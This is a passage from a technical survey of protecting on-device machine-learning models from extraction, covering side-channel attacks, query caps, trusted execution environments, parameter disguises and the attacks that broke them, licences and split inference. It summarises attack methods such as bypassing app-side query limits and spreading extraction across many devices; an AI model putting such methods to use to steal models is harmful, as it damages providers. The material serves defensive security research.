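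Attacks like these can be hard to repeat outside the laboratory. Nayan and colleagues tested DeepSniffer, which infers a model's layers from memory activity. They reproduced its published results, but it failed on models from real apps because the log files were incompatible. Another tool, which recovers parameters by disturbing memory, supported only four outdated types of hardware. The existing software is fragile, but a determined attacker might still be able to adapt it.

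### From the architecture to the parameters

An attacker who knows that a network has 20 layers still lacks its parameters. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) noted that an earlier attack had copied models through a side channel alone, without queries. But the paper's own attack, which used queries, was about a million times more precise.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) studied attacks that recover a model's parameters from a device's power use. These attacks compare recordings of power use, called traces, with the power use predicted from different guesses about the parameters. In the paper's simulations, the number of traces needed for an accurate copy grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of parameters made little difference. The simulations left out the interference and alignment problems of real measurements.

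To see what exponential growth can mean, suppose that a three-layer model needs 10,000 traces and that every extra layer doubles the number. Both figures are invented for illustration. A 20-layer model would then need

$$10{,}000 \times 2^{17} \approx 1.3\ \text{billion traces}.$$

Collecting them would take about ten years at 245 milliseconds per inference, the slowest time measured in *Breaking TinyML*. The paper says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet recovered all the layers of a realistic trained model from an edge device in this way.

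That finding also means that query limits can matter in side-channel attacks. The device produces a trace only when it runs the model, so a cap on inferences also limits the number of traces, provided the attacker cannot bypass it. But the attacker can record traces during the device's normal operation, without sending queries. A sensor that makes one inference a second produces 86,400 traces a day, which are useful to an attacker who knows what the sensor was measuring.

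### When a side channel reduces the queries needed

A side channel can help an attacker without revealing any parameters, because knowing the architecture makes a surrogate easier to train. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs has to guess how many layers the surrogate should have and what image size it should accept. A poor guess wastes queries on a surrogate that can't imitate the original well.

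Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, compared how much different kinds of leaked information help an attacker extract a model. With the best information, extraction performed up to 5.8 times better than with none. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the information leaked from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share, and that the size of the input images was the most useful.

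The 5.8 is the largest improvement they found in the attack's performance. It doesn't mean that an attacker needs 5.8 times fewer queries, but if the same number of queries produces a better copy, the attacker can reach a given quality with fewer.

A query limit based on black-box attacks may be too high if the attacker can also use a side channel. Suppose a useful copy takes 50,000 queries, the provider replaces its model every 30 days, and each user may make 1,000 queries a day. The attacker has only 30,000 answers when the model changes. If a side channel halves the number needed to 25,000, the attacker finishes on day 25. To prevent this, the provider would have to lower the cap to about 830 queries a day, which would reduce honest users' allowance by a sixth.

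The provider can't easily tell how much margin to leave, because it cannot observe what else the attacker knows.

### Attackers who still need queries

Encryption, obfuscation (making code or parameters hard to interpret) and hardware locks make it harder to take a model without querying it, so queries matter more as these defences get stronger. Nayan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary attacker, Alice, who wants a medical model from a phone app. She unpacks the app and finds the model encrypted. She tries to read it from memory, but it runs in a trusted execution environment. She looks for a side channel and finds only scrambled patterns. She then starts to query the model. A query limit would not have affected her earlier attempts, but it could slow her down now.

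A few of these protections are practical even on microcontrollers. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the 2024 TinyML survey found this to be true of locks that stop outsiders from reading or overwriting the chip's memory. If the lock works, an attacker who wants to copy a door camera's model may have to show it pictures one at a time, and a limit on inferences would slow the copying.

Some attackers have no access to the device's files or memory. A website that uses the model in Chrome can send prompts and read the answers, but it doesn't control the visitor's computer. The same is true of an app developer who collects answers from the built-in language model on customers' phones. Both would need a security flaw to reach the parameters, so a quota in the browser or operating system can restrict them. A visitor who uses a locked kiosk for ten minutes is in a similar position.

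A limit in the app can also stop device owners who lack the skill or patience to go beyond the app's normal screen, such as the bank customer in the SODA example. That protection lasts only until someone publishes a tool that makes this easy.

Skilled owners are harder to stop. Strong encryption may keep them from getting the parameters, but the DeMistify tests showed that they can still make the app run its model without checking the limit. To restrict them, the provider would have to put the query count behind the same protection as the parameters, so that the model could not run without updating the count.

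## Can protected hardware restore the provider's control?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can count every query to a model, even if the device's owner edits the app or the operating system. The model's parameters are readable only inside the TEE, and the code there updates the count before it releases an answer.

Hanzlik and colleagues' 2018 system, MLCapsule, used SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment (TEE), to recreate the provider's endpoint on the customer's computer. They wanted the model to be no easier to copy there than behind a server interface.

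### Delivering a model to an enclave

SGX runs a protected program in an isolated area of memory called an enclave. MLCapsule sets one up as follows:

1. The customer downloads the enclave's code and starts it. The customer can read the code first to make sure that it doesn't send queries to the provider.
2. The enclave generates a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
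3. The processor issues an attestation, a signed statement about which code is running in the enclave. The attestation includes the public key, and the customer's computer sends it to the provider.
4. The provider checks the signature and the code, encrypts the parameters with the public key and sends them.
5. The enclave decrypts the parameters and seals them, which means encrypting them with a key that only the same enclave on the same processor can derive. The ordinary part of the computer stores the sealed file.

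From then on the model works offline. For each query, an ordinary app passes the input and the sealed parameters to the enclave and gets back only the answer.

A customer might change the code so that it skips the count or prints the parameters. If the change comes before step 3, the attestation describes the altered code, so the provider sends nothing. If it comes later, the altered program can't derive the key that opens the sealed file.

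The provider sets a maximum number of queries when it sends the parameters. The enclave counts its answers and returns an error once the count reaches the maximum. Hanzlik and colleagues intended this for billing, so that a customer could buy, say, 1,000 queries at a time, but the same counter can also enforce a lifetime cap against extraction. They also describe a version in which the enclave answers only after the provider has signed a hash of the query. The provider could then charge for single queries without seeing them, but the device would need a connection for each one.

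### What the security proof covers

Hanzlik and colleagues define the secrecy of a model through a game. An attacker $A$ faces either the real system or a simulation, which doesn't contain the parameters and can only pass queries to a model on a server. The system keeps the model secret if the difference

$$\big|\Pr[A=1 \mid \text{real}] - \Pr[A=1 \mid \text{simulated}]\big|$$

is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power, where $A=1$ means that the attacker guesses "real".

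The proof assumes that nobody can forge an attestation, so the public key in it must belong to a genuine enclave. It also assumes that nobody without the private key can tell the encrypted parameters from an encrypted string of zeros. The provider could therefore have sent encrypted zeros and answered every query from a server without the attacker noticing, so the attacker can learn nothing from the enclave that they couldn't have learned from a server.

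The proof does not limit how much the model's answers reveal. An attacker can still train a surrogate on them, and Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that hosted services don't prevent this either. The proof also covers only the parameters, because MLCapsule treats the network's architecture as public.

### The cost on a desktop computer

MLCapsule wraps each standard layer of a network in code that copies the sealed parameters into the enclave, decrypts them, does the layer's usual calculation and frees the memory. Hanzlik and colleagues timed two image classifiers wrapped this way on a desktop with an Intel i7-6700 processor. They also ran PRADA, the detector that tests the distances between a user's queries, inside the enclave with 3,000 stored pictures.

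| Task | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a picture with VGG-16 | 736 ms | 1,145 ms | 1.6 times |
| Classify a picture with MobileNet | 197 ms | 427 ms | 2.2 times |
| PRADA check, handwritten digits | 2.6 ms | 35 ms | 13.5 times |
| PRADA check, small photographs | 10.1 ms | 38 ms | 3.8 times |
| PRADA check, traffic signs | 440 ms | 2,200 ms | 5 times |

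All these tasks ran on the main processor, so the table doesn't show how much speed a model loses when it can't use a graphics processor.

The slowdown depended on the type of layer. Convolutional layers, which apply a small filter across a picture, took at most 2.3 times as long in the enclave. Fully connected layers took 12 to 25 times as long because they have far more parameters to copy and decrypt. Hanzlik and colleagues suspect that the compiler also optimised the ordinary versions better.

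Limited memory caused further delays. SGX reserved 128 MB on this machine, but a program could use only about 90 MB of it. The largest layer tested had 64 MB of parameters and needed another 64 MB for the sealed copy, so it didn't fit and took one second. Hanzlik and colleagues then had the enclave decrypt 2 MB at a time, which cut the time to 0.097 seconds.

PRADA hit the same memory limit. The traffic-sign pictures in this test measured 215 by 215 pixels in three colours, or about 139 KB each at one byte per value. Storing 3,000 of them takes 416 MB, more than four times the usable memory. Each check on these pictures took almost twice as long as classifying one with VGG-16. The smaller pictures fitted in memory, and their delay of 35 to 38 ms would be acceptable for many apps. These tests measured only the delay, not whether PRADA detected attackers, and running it in an enclave does not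 make its statistics more reliable.

A detector that keeps no history was much faster. Hanzlik and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise artificial pictures that attackers use to work out a model's architecture. It took 0.8 ms per picture and classified all 1,000 test pictures correctly, though the researchers point out that the attack was not designed to avoid detection.

Unlike SODA, a detector in the enclave doesn't have to upload anything to the provider, and customers can confirm from the code that their queries never leave the machine.

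### When the hardware breaks

MLCapsule's guarantees depend on the security of the hardware it runs on. Its prototype used SGX, and in 2018 other researchers presented Foreshadow, an attack that extracted secret keys from SGX. In their paper, Hanzlik and colleagues called the attack devastating and advised against using that generation of SGX in practice. They had built the prototype on SGX because it was available, and argued that the design would work on any TEE that met their formal requirements.

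Breaking into an enclave does more harm when it holds a model than when it holds most other secrets. If an attacker opens an enclave that holds one customer's payment details, the other customers' details stay safe. But every customer has the same model, so the attacker needs to break into only one computer. With a stolen attestation key, the attacker wouldn't need to do even that, because an ordinary program could pose as an enclave and receive the parameters. The provider can stop sending models to vulnerable processors, but it can't take back a copy that has already leaked.

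The formal model also assumes that nobody can roll an enclave back to an earlier state, which SGX alone doesn't prevent. The proof doesn't cover side channels either, though Hanzlik and colleagues argue that programmers can avoid many of these leaks by writing code whose memory accesses don't depend on secret data.

They also expected that almost every PC with an Intel processor would eventually have SGX, but Intel dropped it from its newer PC processors and kept it for servers.

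### Smaller devices and larger models

Language models are much larger than the networks in these tests. PrismML's smallest version of Bonsai 27B occupies 3.9 GB, about 43 times the memory available to an MLCapsule enclave. The enclave could load the model piece by piece, but it would have to repeat this for every word, because each word requires all the parameters. On the 2018 desktop, a layer with 64 MB of parameters took 92 ms longer inside the enclave than outside. At that rate, Bonsai would need more than five extra seconds per word.

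*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists newer TEE designs from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia that ease the old memory limits, but adds that few devices have them and that securing the accelerator remains difficult. An accelerator is a graphics processor or similar chip that quickly does a neural network's many multiplications. On most devices it lies outside the TEE, so a provider has to choose between running the model slowly in protected memory and running it quickly on a chip that the owner can observe.

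An app developer may not have access to the TEE. Most phones have Arm's TrustZone, which separates a "secure world" from the ordinary operating system. But *AnBridge* (Farina, Della Corte and colleagues) reports that manufacturers hesitate to let outside developers put code in the secure world, because a flaw in one trusted program can endanger everything else on the phone. The few programs they accept must first pass the manufacturer's tests.

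According to the 2024 TinyML survey, many microcontrollers have no TEE. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the survey also describes TLS, the usual encryption protocol for internet connections, as too demanding for these chips. That would make it hard to deliver encrypted parameters after the sale. The survey does describe secure boot, in which the chip starts only programs signed by the manufacturer, as practical.

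A manufacturer could therefore treat the whole microcontroller as the protected area. It would install the model and the query counter at the factory, lock the memory against reading, and use secure boot to stop the owner from installing a program that doesn't count queries. This needs no attestation, because the manufacturer knows what it installed. However, nothing inside the chip separates the model from the rest of the program, so a bug in the networking code could expose the model's parameters. The counter would also still wear out the flash memory.

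### Protecting only part of the network

Since whole models run slowly in a TEE, researchers have tried protecting only part of a network. DarkneTZ, for example, puts a few sensitive layers in the TEE and leaves the others outside. According to *TBNet* (2024), an attacker can record what goes into and comes out of the protected layers, then train substitutes that behave the same way. This is extraction by queries on a smaller scale, with the attacker getting the inputs and outputs from the layers outside the TEE.

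Other systems split the network into a small component that runs in the TEE and a large one that runs on the graphics processor. A weakness of this approach, according to *Amulet* (2025), is that the larger component still contains some of what the model learned. Supporters reply that the provider can choose the protected part more carefully. *TensorShield* (2025) proposes shielding only the blocks of parameters that matter most for theft and for leaks of training data.

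*TEESlice* (2024) divides the model before training. Whatever the model learns from private data goes into small "slices", and only these need to run in the TEE. In the paper's evaluation, this protected the model about as well as shielding all of it, with about a tenth of the computation. If that result holds up, an attacker who sees everything outside the TEE has only black-box access, and a query counter next to the slices would be useful.

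### Disguising the parameters

In another compromise, developed for large language models, the TEE disguises the parameters before giving them to the accelerator. If a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a table of parameters $W$, the TEE releases only a disguised table $\widetilde W$. The accelerator calculates $X\widetilde W$, and the TEE converts the result into $XW$.

One simple disguise multiplies each column of $W$ by a secret number, and the TEE undoes this by dividing the matching column of the result by the same number. In a layer 1,536 units wide, the accelerator does 1,536 multiplications for each number in the result, while the TEE does one division.

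A much stronger disguise would add a random number to every parameter, so that $\widetilde W = W + R$. The TEE would then have to subtract $XR$ from the result, but calculating $XR$ takes as much work as calculating $XW$. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that practical systems therefore use disguises with a simple structure, such as reordering the columns, scaling them or changing only a few entries. The simple structure reduces the TEE's work, but attackers can exploit it.

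Three papers from 2026 show how serious this weakness is. Saini and colleagues studied systems that save time by building all their random masks from a small set prepared in advance, which amounts to reusing a secret key. They recovered the secrets of one layer of the language model LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, even though they assumed that the TEE itself was perfect. The model has 32 layers, so attacking all of them at that pace would take a little over three hours.

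The attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) targets ArrowCloak, a defence published a year earlier. In tests on six combinations of model and task, the attack recovered between 99.92 and 100 per cent of the secret column order. It needed no queries to the protected model, so a query counter would have recorded nothing.

Zhou and colleagues attacked several published schemes on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In their tests, a company had adapted a public model to its own task, and the attacker knew which public model it was. The baseline was an attacker who had no access to the protected parameters and retrained the public model on 1 per cent of the task data. An attacker who also had the disguised parameters made a copy that was on average 1.45 times as accurate as the baseline. With the original parameters, the figure was 1.46 times, so the disguises gave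 almost no protection.

This attack uses some queries to label a small set of examples, typically less than 1 per cent of the original training data. That means fewer than 670 examples for one of the language tasks and fewer than 3,930 for the largest. Under a cap of 1,000 queries a day, labelling even the largest set would take no more than four days.

Zhou and colleagues propose a more complicated disguise that reduced the copies to the black-box level on average. They tested it only against their existing attack, not against one adapted to the new disguise, and don't claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak was broken soon after it was proposed, which is a reason to wait for such tests. A company that trains its model from scratch is less exposed to Zhou and colleagues' attack, because there is no public model to compare it with, but the attack by Saini and colleagues doesn't depend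 on a public model.

### Protected virtual machines on Android

Since version 13, Android has offered app developers a different kind of isolation, the protected virtual machine. It behaves like a separate computer inside the phone, with its own small operating system and memory. A program called a hypervisor runs beneath both systems and stops Android from reading the virtual machine's memory.

Farina and colleagues ran a model inside a virtual machine on a Pixel 7 Pro. The model is encrypted in the app, and the developer's server releases the decryption key only after an attestation shows that the virtual machine is running the right code. The server can also withhold the key if the phone's owner has unlocked the bootloader. In one example, the model checks whether a user's comment follows a social network's rules, so the owner may have a reason to attack it.

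The virtual machine hardly slowed these models once they were loaded. Checking a comment took 410 ms instead of 407, and classifying a picture took 2.6 ms instead of 2.5. But loading the 26 MB comment model for the first time took 765 ms instead of 207, and these are small models. Graphics processors are harder to include because in this prototype a virtual machine needs exclusive use of any component it is working with.

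Farina and colleagues explicitly exclude model extraction through inputs from the attacks they defend against. A developer could add a query counter, since every query must pass through code in the virtual machine. But Android can stop and restart the virtual machine at any time, so the counter would need protection against rollback. Android's support for rollback protection is still experimental, according to *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026).

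Kuhne and colleagues argue that Android's system isn't a full trusted execution environment. It relies on a single hypervisor, and one bug there could expose every virtual machine. Phone makers may also leave memory encryption off to save power, which makes it easier to carry out physical attacks such as recording the signals between the processor and its memory. An owner who wants to copy the model already has the physical access these attacks require.

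Google takes a more favourable view of its hypervisor, which has passed a formal security certification. Google says many TEEs in use are uncertified or certified only to a lower level, and that it will require phone makers to meet the same standard for various security functions.

Kuhne and colleagues propose moving the virtual machines into a newer Arm TEE, which encrypts each machine's memory with a separate key. They had no hardware with this feature, so they tested their design on a simulator and an older Arm board. Performance hardly suffered in these tests, but they couldn't measure it on a phone.

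### Google's AI seal

Google has begun to use Android's protected virtual machines for AI. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) reported in May that Android 17 would include a feature called AISeal. On 7 October, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) described it as a vault for the personal information that an AI assistant needs, such as emails, messages and calendar entries.

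AISeal keeps this information separate from Android. If an attacker takes over Android, the data should remain encrypted and out of reach. Ang and Jiang describe an assistant that looks up and summarises the user's appointments inside the vault, with controls that let only the summary out.

The feature therefore protects the user's data from someone who has broken into the phone. But in extraction, the phone's owner may be the attacker, and the secret belongs to the company that made the model. AISeal doesn't yet contain the model either. Ang and Jiang say that it will run models through "future integrations with AICore", the Android service that runs Gemini Nano and enforces its quotas.

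The Egyptian news site elbalad.news reports in *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق* that Google has started to introduce the protected storage but hasn't named any phones that have it or said when models will run in the vault. Google is also working on direct access to the phone's AI accelerator, which a language model would need to run at a useful speed.

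Once Google moves Gemini Nano into the vault, the same isolation could also protect the model. If a compromised Android can't read the virtual machine, an owner who has deliberately altered Android will also find it hard to read. Google could then keep the parameters and the quota count inside it, but would have to design the vault to resist attacks by the owner, including physical ones.

### Which parts of a limit a TEE protects

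A TEE protects some of the things that a rate limit relies on better than others.

| What the limit relies on | Check in an ordinary app | Check in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Path of each query | The owner can bypass the check | The model runs only through the check, as long as the isolation holds |
| Stored count | The owner can restore an old file | Safe only with added rollback protection |
| Clock | The owner can change it | Safe only if the TEE has its own clock |
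| Identity | The owner can reinstall the app or report a false serial number | The attacker needs another genuine device |

Protected hardware helps most with securing the query path, which is the hardest part to protect with software alone. A trusted execution environment (TEE) with a hardware counter can also enforce a lifetime cap on queries offline, because such a cap doesn't require a clock.

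This control uses scarce resources. A record of 50,000 small pictures fits in an ordinary phone app but not in a 90 MB enclave, which has room only for their fingerprints. On a phone, the overhead is acceptable for small models such as the comment checker. For language models, providers are still waiting for accelerators that work inside the protected area.

A TEE also makes it harder for one person to appear as many users. Hanzlik and colleagues argue that a provider can link each enclave to a customer and exclude anyone who attacks the model. Attestation alone may not be enough, because SGX signs its statements anonymously to protect customers' privacy. The provider would also need something like a paid account. Each enclave still counts only its own queries, so an attacker can spread an extraction over many phones without breaking into any of them.

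## Can occasional contact with a server replace the endpoint?

Protected hardware can count the queries on one device, but it can't compare that device with others. A provider could regain some of that ability if devices contacted a server now and then to report their queries or renew a licence. In a stricter design, the server keeps part of the model, so the device needs a connection for every inference.

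### Reporting queries to the provider

*TinyMLOps* (2022), an overview of the practical problems of running models on users' devices, suggests recording how many requests each user makes and how long the model takes to answer. The device could send these figures when it is next on Wi-Fi, or ask the user's permission first. The paper suggests this for finding performance problems, but a provider could also use the figures to look for attempts to extract the model.

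A query count takes only a few bytes. It would expose someone who makes 50,000 queries on one phone when most owners make ten a day, but not someone who makes 500 on each of 100 phones. To connect those phones, the provider needs to know something about the queries themselves. For example, if devices upload fingerprints of their queries, the provider could spot near-copies of one picture from dozens of phones. SODA uploads compressed queries, but Atrey and colleagues left attackers who work together to future research.

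Sending fingerprints also takes more energy. A sensor that makes one inference a second and uploads a 32-byte fingerprint of each would send 2.8 MB a day. Over a low-power radio that carries 1 KB a second (an illustrative figure), the upload would take 46 minutes a day. A phone charging on Wi-Fi could send the same amount without its owner noticing.

If the device reports once a day, an attacker can collect 50,000 answers from a small, fast model in under a minute, long before the next report. The attacker can also keep the device offline or alter the app to report a false count. The provider can't distinguish an attacker who blocks reports from an honest owner who is offline. It can get around this only by making the model stop working when reports are missing, which turns the reporting system into a licence.

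### What the reports reveal about users

*TinyMLOps* points out that if devices regularly share their data for analysis, the privacy argument for running the model locally no longer holds. Sending summaries reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. If a camera runs its model only when something moves, hourly counts of those runs show when people are at home. Compressed queries offer little privacy if the provider has a decoder, as with SODA. Even if nobody can reverse a fingerprint, the provider can test a guess. For example, if it has a copy of a photograph, it can calculate the photograph's fingerprint and look up which device submitted the same one.

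The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. A report linked to an account or serial number is usually personal data, and so is a coded query if someone can reasonably trace it back to the user. The provider must then have a legal ground for collecting the data, tell users about the collection, and collect only what the purpose requires. Preventing theft could be a legitimate interest, but the provider has to weigh it against users' interests. A daily total is easier to justify than a fingerprint of every query. For health data, a legitimate interest isn't enough, and the provider needs explicit consent or another specific exception.

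The EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires a company to get consent before reading information from a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Monitoring for model extraction mainly benefits the provider, so this exception may not apply. If users are free to refuse, attackers will refuse, and the provider will monitor mostly honest people.

### Finding a pattern without identifying anyone

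With private aggregation, a provider can learn a total without seeing any one device's contribution. One method is secret sharing. Suppose a phone has made 900 queries. It sends a random number, say 317, to one server and the remaining 583 to a second server run by another organisation. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all phones, and adding the two sums gives the total number of queries. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large number, so that neither piece alone reveals anything about the phone's count. The two organisations could still recover each phone's count by pooling their data.

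An exact total can still reveal something about one person if somebody compares it with the total for everyone else. Differential privacy hides each person's contribution by adding random noise. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis, 2026) distinguishes local noise, which a system adds before storing the data, from global noise, which it adds to the collected data.

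This choice can determine whether the provider notices an attack. Suppose a million phones report whether they made more than 400 queries today, and that only an attacker's 100 phones did. With local noise, each phone tells the truth with a probability of 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise. The expected number of "yes" reports is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.25 + 100 \times 0.5 = 250{,}050.$$

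The standard deviation is about 433, so the attacker's 50 extra reports are too few to stand out from the noise. If the two servers instead add noise to the finished total, the error is typically only one or two phones for the same level of formal privacy, and the attacker's 100 phones are easy to see.

On a real service, some honest phones would also exceed 400 queries. If about 5,000 normally do, an increase of 100 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. An attacker who has altered the phones can also make them all report "no". Even if the pattern is clear, the provider learns only that an attack is under way, not which phones are involved. It could lower everyone's limit or replace the model, but it couldn't close the attacker's account. No published system appears to use private aggregation to detect extraction.

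### Licences that expire

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a licence tied to one device. As in MLCapsule, the vendor first checks an attestation. It then sends a token containing the key to the model's parameters. Only that device's TEE can read the token, so copying the model file or the token to another device doesn't work.

The proposal also allows a TPM, a security chip that stores keys but doesn't run models, to hold the key. The decrypted parameters could then be in ordinary memory, where the owner may be able to read them, so the model would have to run inside a TEE.

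The provider can limit such a licence with an end date, a maximum number of inferences, or both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes both kinds of limit for AI chips, with a regulator rationing computation. A chip that has used up its quota needs a new licence, which may arrive on physical media. A technician could likewise renew a factory sensor's licence with a memory stick. The paper identifies forgery as a major risk, so the device should accept only licences with the provider's digital signature. Including a new random number in each request, as replay-protected storage does, would stop the owner from reusing an old licence.

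Renewal gives the provider another chance to check the device's software. In *GuaranTEE* (2024), a system that runs models in a newer type of Arm TEE, the provider may request another attestation before it sends an updated model. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) likewise describes a device that can ask for updates periodically. Tsiatsikas and colleagues (2025) describe a design for microcontrollers with a protected region. It uses two signed tokens, one about the device and one about the model.

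A renewal shows the server that the device is in use, what software it runs, its network address and how many inferences it has made, and it doesn't have to include any queries. However, attestation doesn't measure the user's intentions, so an attacker with an unaltered phone will pass every check.

Suppose a licence lasts 30 days and allows 100,000 inferences. An extraction that needs 50,000 queries uses only half of that, so the attacker can finish before the first renewal. A sensor that makes one inference a second needs

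$$60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 30 = 2{,}592{,}000$$

inferences in the same period, and would use up its allowance in 28 hours. If the provider raised the allowance to suit the sensor, an attacker could complete 51 such extractions on one licence.

The licence works better for an app that people use ten times a day. An allowance of 1,000 queries per 30 days would be generous, but an attacker with one phone would still need 50 licences and about four years. An attacker with 50 phones would need only the first licence on each. To prevent this, the provider would have to notice that the phones belonged to one attacker, perhaps from payment details or network addresses, before it issued the licences.

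The provider could also shorten the licence and reduce the allowance in proportion. The table assumes that the device answers in 100 ms and that the attacker uses each allowance immediately.

| Licence period | Inferences allowed | Time to collect 50,000 answers | Renewals needed | Longest time offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100,000 | 83 minutes | 0 | 30 days |
| 7 days | 23,334 | 14 days | 2 | 7 days |
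| 1 day | 3,334 | 14 days | 14 | 1 day |

The daily licence gives the provider 14 opportunities to notice the attack instead of the weekly licence's two, though it doesn't slow the attacker any more. However, an honest user loses the model after a day offline. A fault at the licence server could also disable the model on every device within a day, and if the provider went out of business, the model would stop working permanently. Each renewal uses little data or battery power.

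### Why revoking a licence doesn't recall a copy

If the provider suspects extraction, it can refuse to renew the licence, and the original model will stop working on that device. The attacker's surrogate will keep working, because it is a separate model with its own parameters and needs neither the licence nor the key.

Revoking access to a hosted model also stops further queries, but the customer keeps the answers already received. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes access controls that admit only identified customers and let a platform revoke access for an organisation, a project or a single access key. At an endpoint, the provider can cut off an attacker partway through. With an on-device model on a 30-day licence, the provider may first see the query count weeks after the attacker has finished.

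*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) warns that an attacker can use what they learn from one device's model to attack other devices. Disabling the first device doesn't protect the others. The provider could update the model on every device. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* estimates that minor updates change 2 to 5 per cent of the parameters, which makes them 95 to 98 per cent smaller to download than a whole model. But after such a small change, many of the inputs that fooled the old version may still fool the new one.

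### Keeping part of the model on a server

If the device needs the server to complete each inference, an attacker can't query the model between contacts. *SLIP* (2024), a design for language models, runs most of the computation on the device and keeps a small but important part of the model on the server.

A layer of the model multiplies its input $a$ by a table of parameters $W$. A standard mathematical method, singular value decomposition, writes this table as a sum of simpler ones in order of importance:

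$$W=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sigma_j u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

The size of $\sigma_j$ shows how much term $j$ contributes. In the layers that SLIP splits, the server keeps the first $k$ terms ($W_S$) and the device gets the rest ($W_D$). In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten terms from some kinds of layer in a single block ruined the model's predictions.

For each split layer, the two computers then work as follows:

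1. Before the query arrives, the server chooses a random list of numbers $r$ and calculates $W_D r$.
2. The server adds $r$ to the layer's input and sends $a+r$ to the device.
3. The device calculates $W_D(a+r)$ and returns the result.
4. The server subtracts $W_D r$, adds its own part $W_S a$, and completes the layer.

Without the random numbers, the device's owner could record a layer's inputs and outputs over many queries and solve a set of linear equations for the missing parameters.

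Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, proved that an owner who follows these steps learns nothing beyond the model's inputs and outputs and the part already on the device. They also designed a version that detects false results from a dishonest device. The overall protection depends on $W_D$ being safe to release, meaning that it gives an attacker no significant advantage over querying alone. The evidence for this is experimental. *SLIP* reports that retraining the exposed part of the Phi-2 language model on public data didn't restore its performance when the device did 92 to 97.5 per cent of the computation. But it also shows that keeping only one term on the server isn't safe, because an attacker can recover it with a small number of queries.

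Splitting the model doesn't prevent extraction by queries. According to *SLIP*, the only known responses are ad hoc measures such as rate limits and noisy answers. But the server takes part in every inference, so it can enforce a rate limit as strictly as an endpoint can. It also receives the input, so it can run a detector such as PRADA.

Users lose much of the benefit of a local model under split inference, which brings back the drawbacks of cloud models that Sun and colleagues list, including the upload of raw data. The device's radio also has to stay on during every query.

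The delay depends on the network. In SLIP's simulation of a simplified Llama 2 model, computation on the device took 150 ms, data transfer 71 ms and computation on the server less than 1 ms. A third of the layers were split. If the model had 32 layers, as the smallest Llama 2 does, about 11 were split and each needed at least one round trip, for an average of less than 7 ms per trip. On a mobile connection with a 40 ms round trip, the network alone would add at least 440 ms.

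The provider may also save less computation than it hopes. In the simulation, only 1.5 per cent of the operations remained on the server, but preparing the random numbers adds work. Calculating $W_D r$ requires as many multiplications as the device does in step 3, and the server needs new random numbers for every query. *SLIP* acknowledges that this preparation takes a lot of computation.

### Counting queries without reading them

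A server can take part in every query while learning much less about it than if it received the query itself. In one version of MLCapsule, the server signs a hash of each query. Hanzlik and colleagues require a hash function for which nobody can find two queries with the same hash, so that one signature can't authorise answers to two different queries. The device needs only one round trip to the server per query, but its trusted execution environment (TEE) has to run the whole model.

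The server can record who made each query and when, which is enough to enforce a rate limit, but it can't use the hashes to spot similar pictures. Hashing also doesn't fully hide short or predictable queries. If the input is a four-digit code, the server can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. The enclave could prevent this by adding a random number to each query before hashing it.

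Alternatively, the server could run its share of the model in a TEE too. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe HybridTEE, which splits a model between a TEE on the device and one on a remote machine and encrypts the data passed between them. The provider could then count requests without seeing their contents.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. But in tests by Trieu and colleagues, a model using it took roughly 1,000 times as long to respond as one protected by differential privacy. They note that encryption protects the inputs and parameters during inference but doesn't stop an attacker from learning from the outputs. Encryption also prevents the provider from examining queries for signs of extraction.

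### Devices that are usually online

Some phones already send harder requests to a larger model on a server, as Apple's do with Private Cloud Compute. The provider can count those requests and cut off an account immediately, so the larger model has the protection of an endpoint. The smaller model on the phone does not, because an attacker can query it without contacting the server. This arrangement works best if the abilities the provider most wants to protect exist only in the larger model.

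A regular connection also makes licences less burdensome. A phone that joins Wi-Fi every night can renew a daily licence without its owner noticing. If an app allows 100 queries a day and most people make ten, an attacker with 100 phones needs five days to collect 50,000 answers. The server's records would show 100 phones using their full allowance every day, which is suspicious even without any information about the queries. Before renewing their licences, the provider can check whether the phones share an account or payment card.

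High query counts are normal for a busy camera or sensor, so the provider would also need to see the inputs. Some doorbell cameras already upload their video to the manufacturer's servers for storage. The manufacturer could check that video for extraction attempts without collecting anything new, but EU law would still require it to justify using the recordings for a second purpose.

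## What protects an on-device model when queries cannot be counted?

A provider that can't count queries can still limit what each answer reveals, or build protection into the model before shipping it. These defences keep no record of past queries, so most fit on a microcontroller, and an attacker gains nothing by resetting the device.

### Returning only the top answer

The measure that requires the least computation is to return the most likely class and discard the scores for the others. A processor can find the largest of ten scores in almost no time. Huckelberry and colleagues call limiting the output this way best practice on microcontrollers, unless the application needs the confidence scores.

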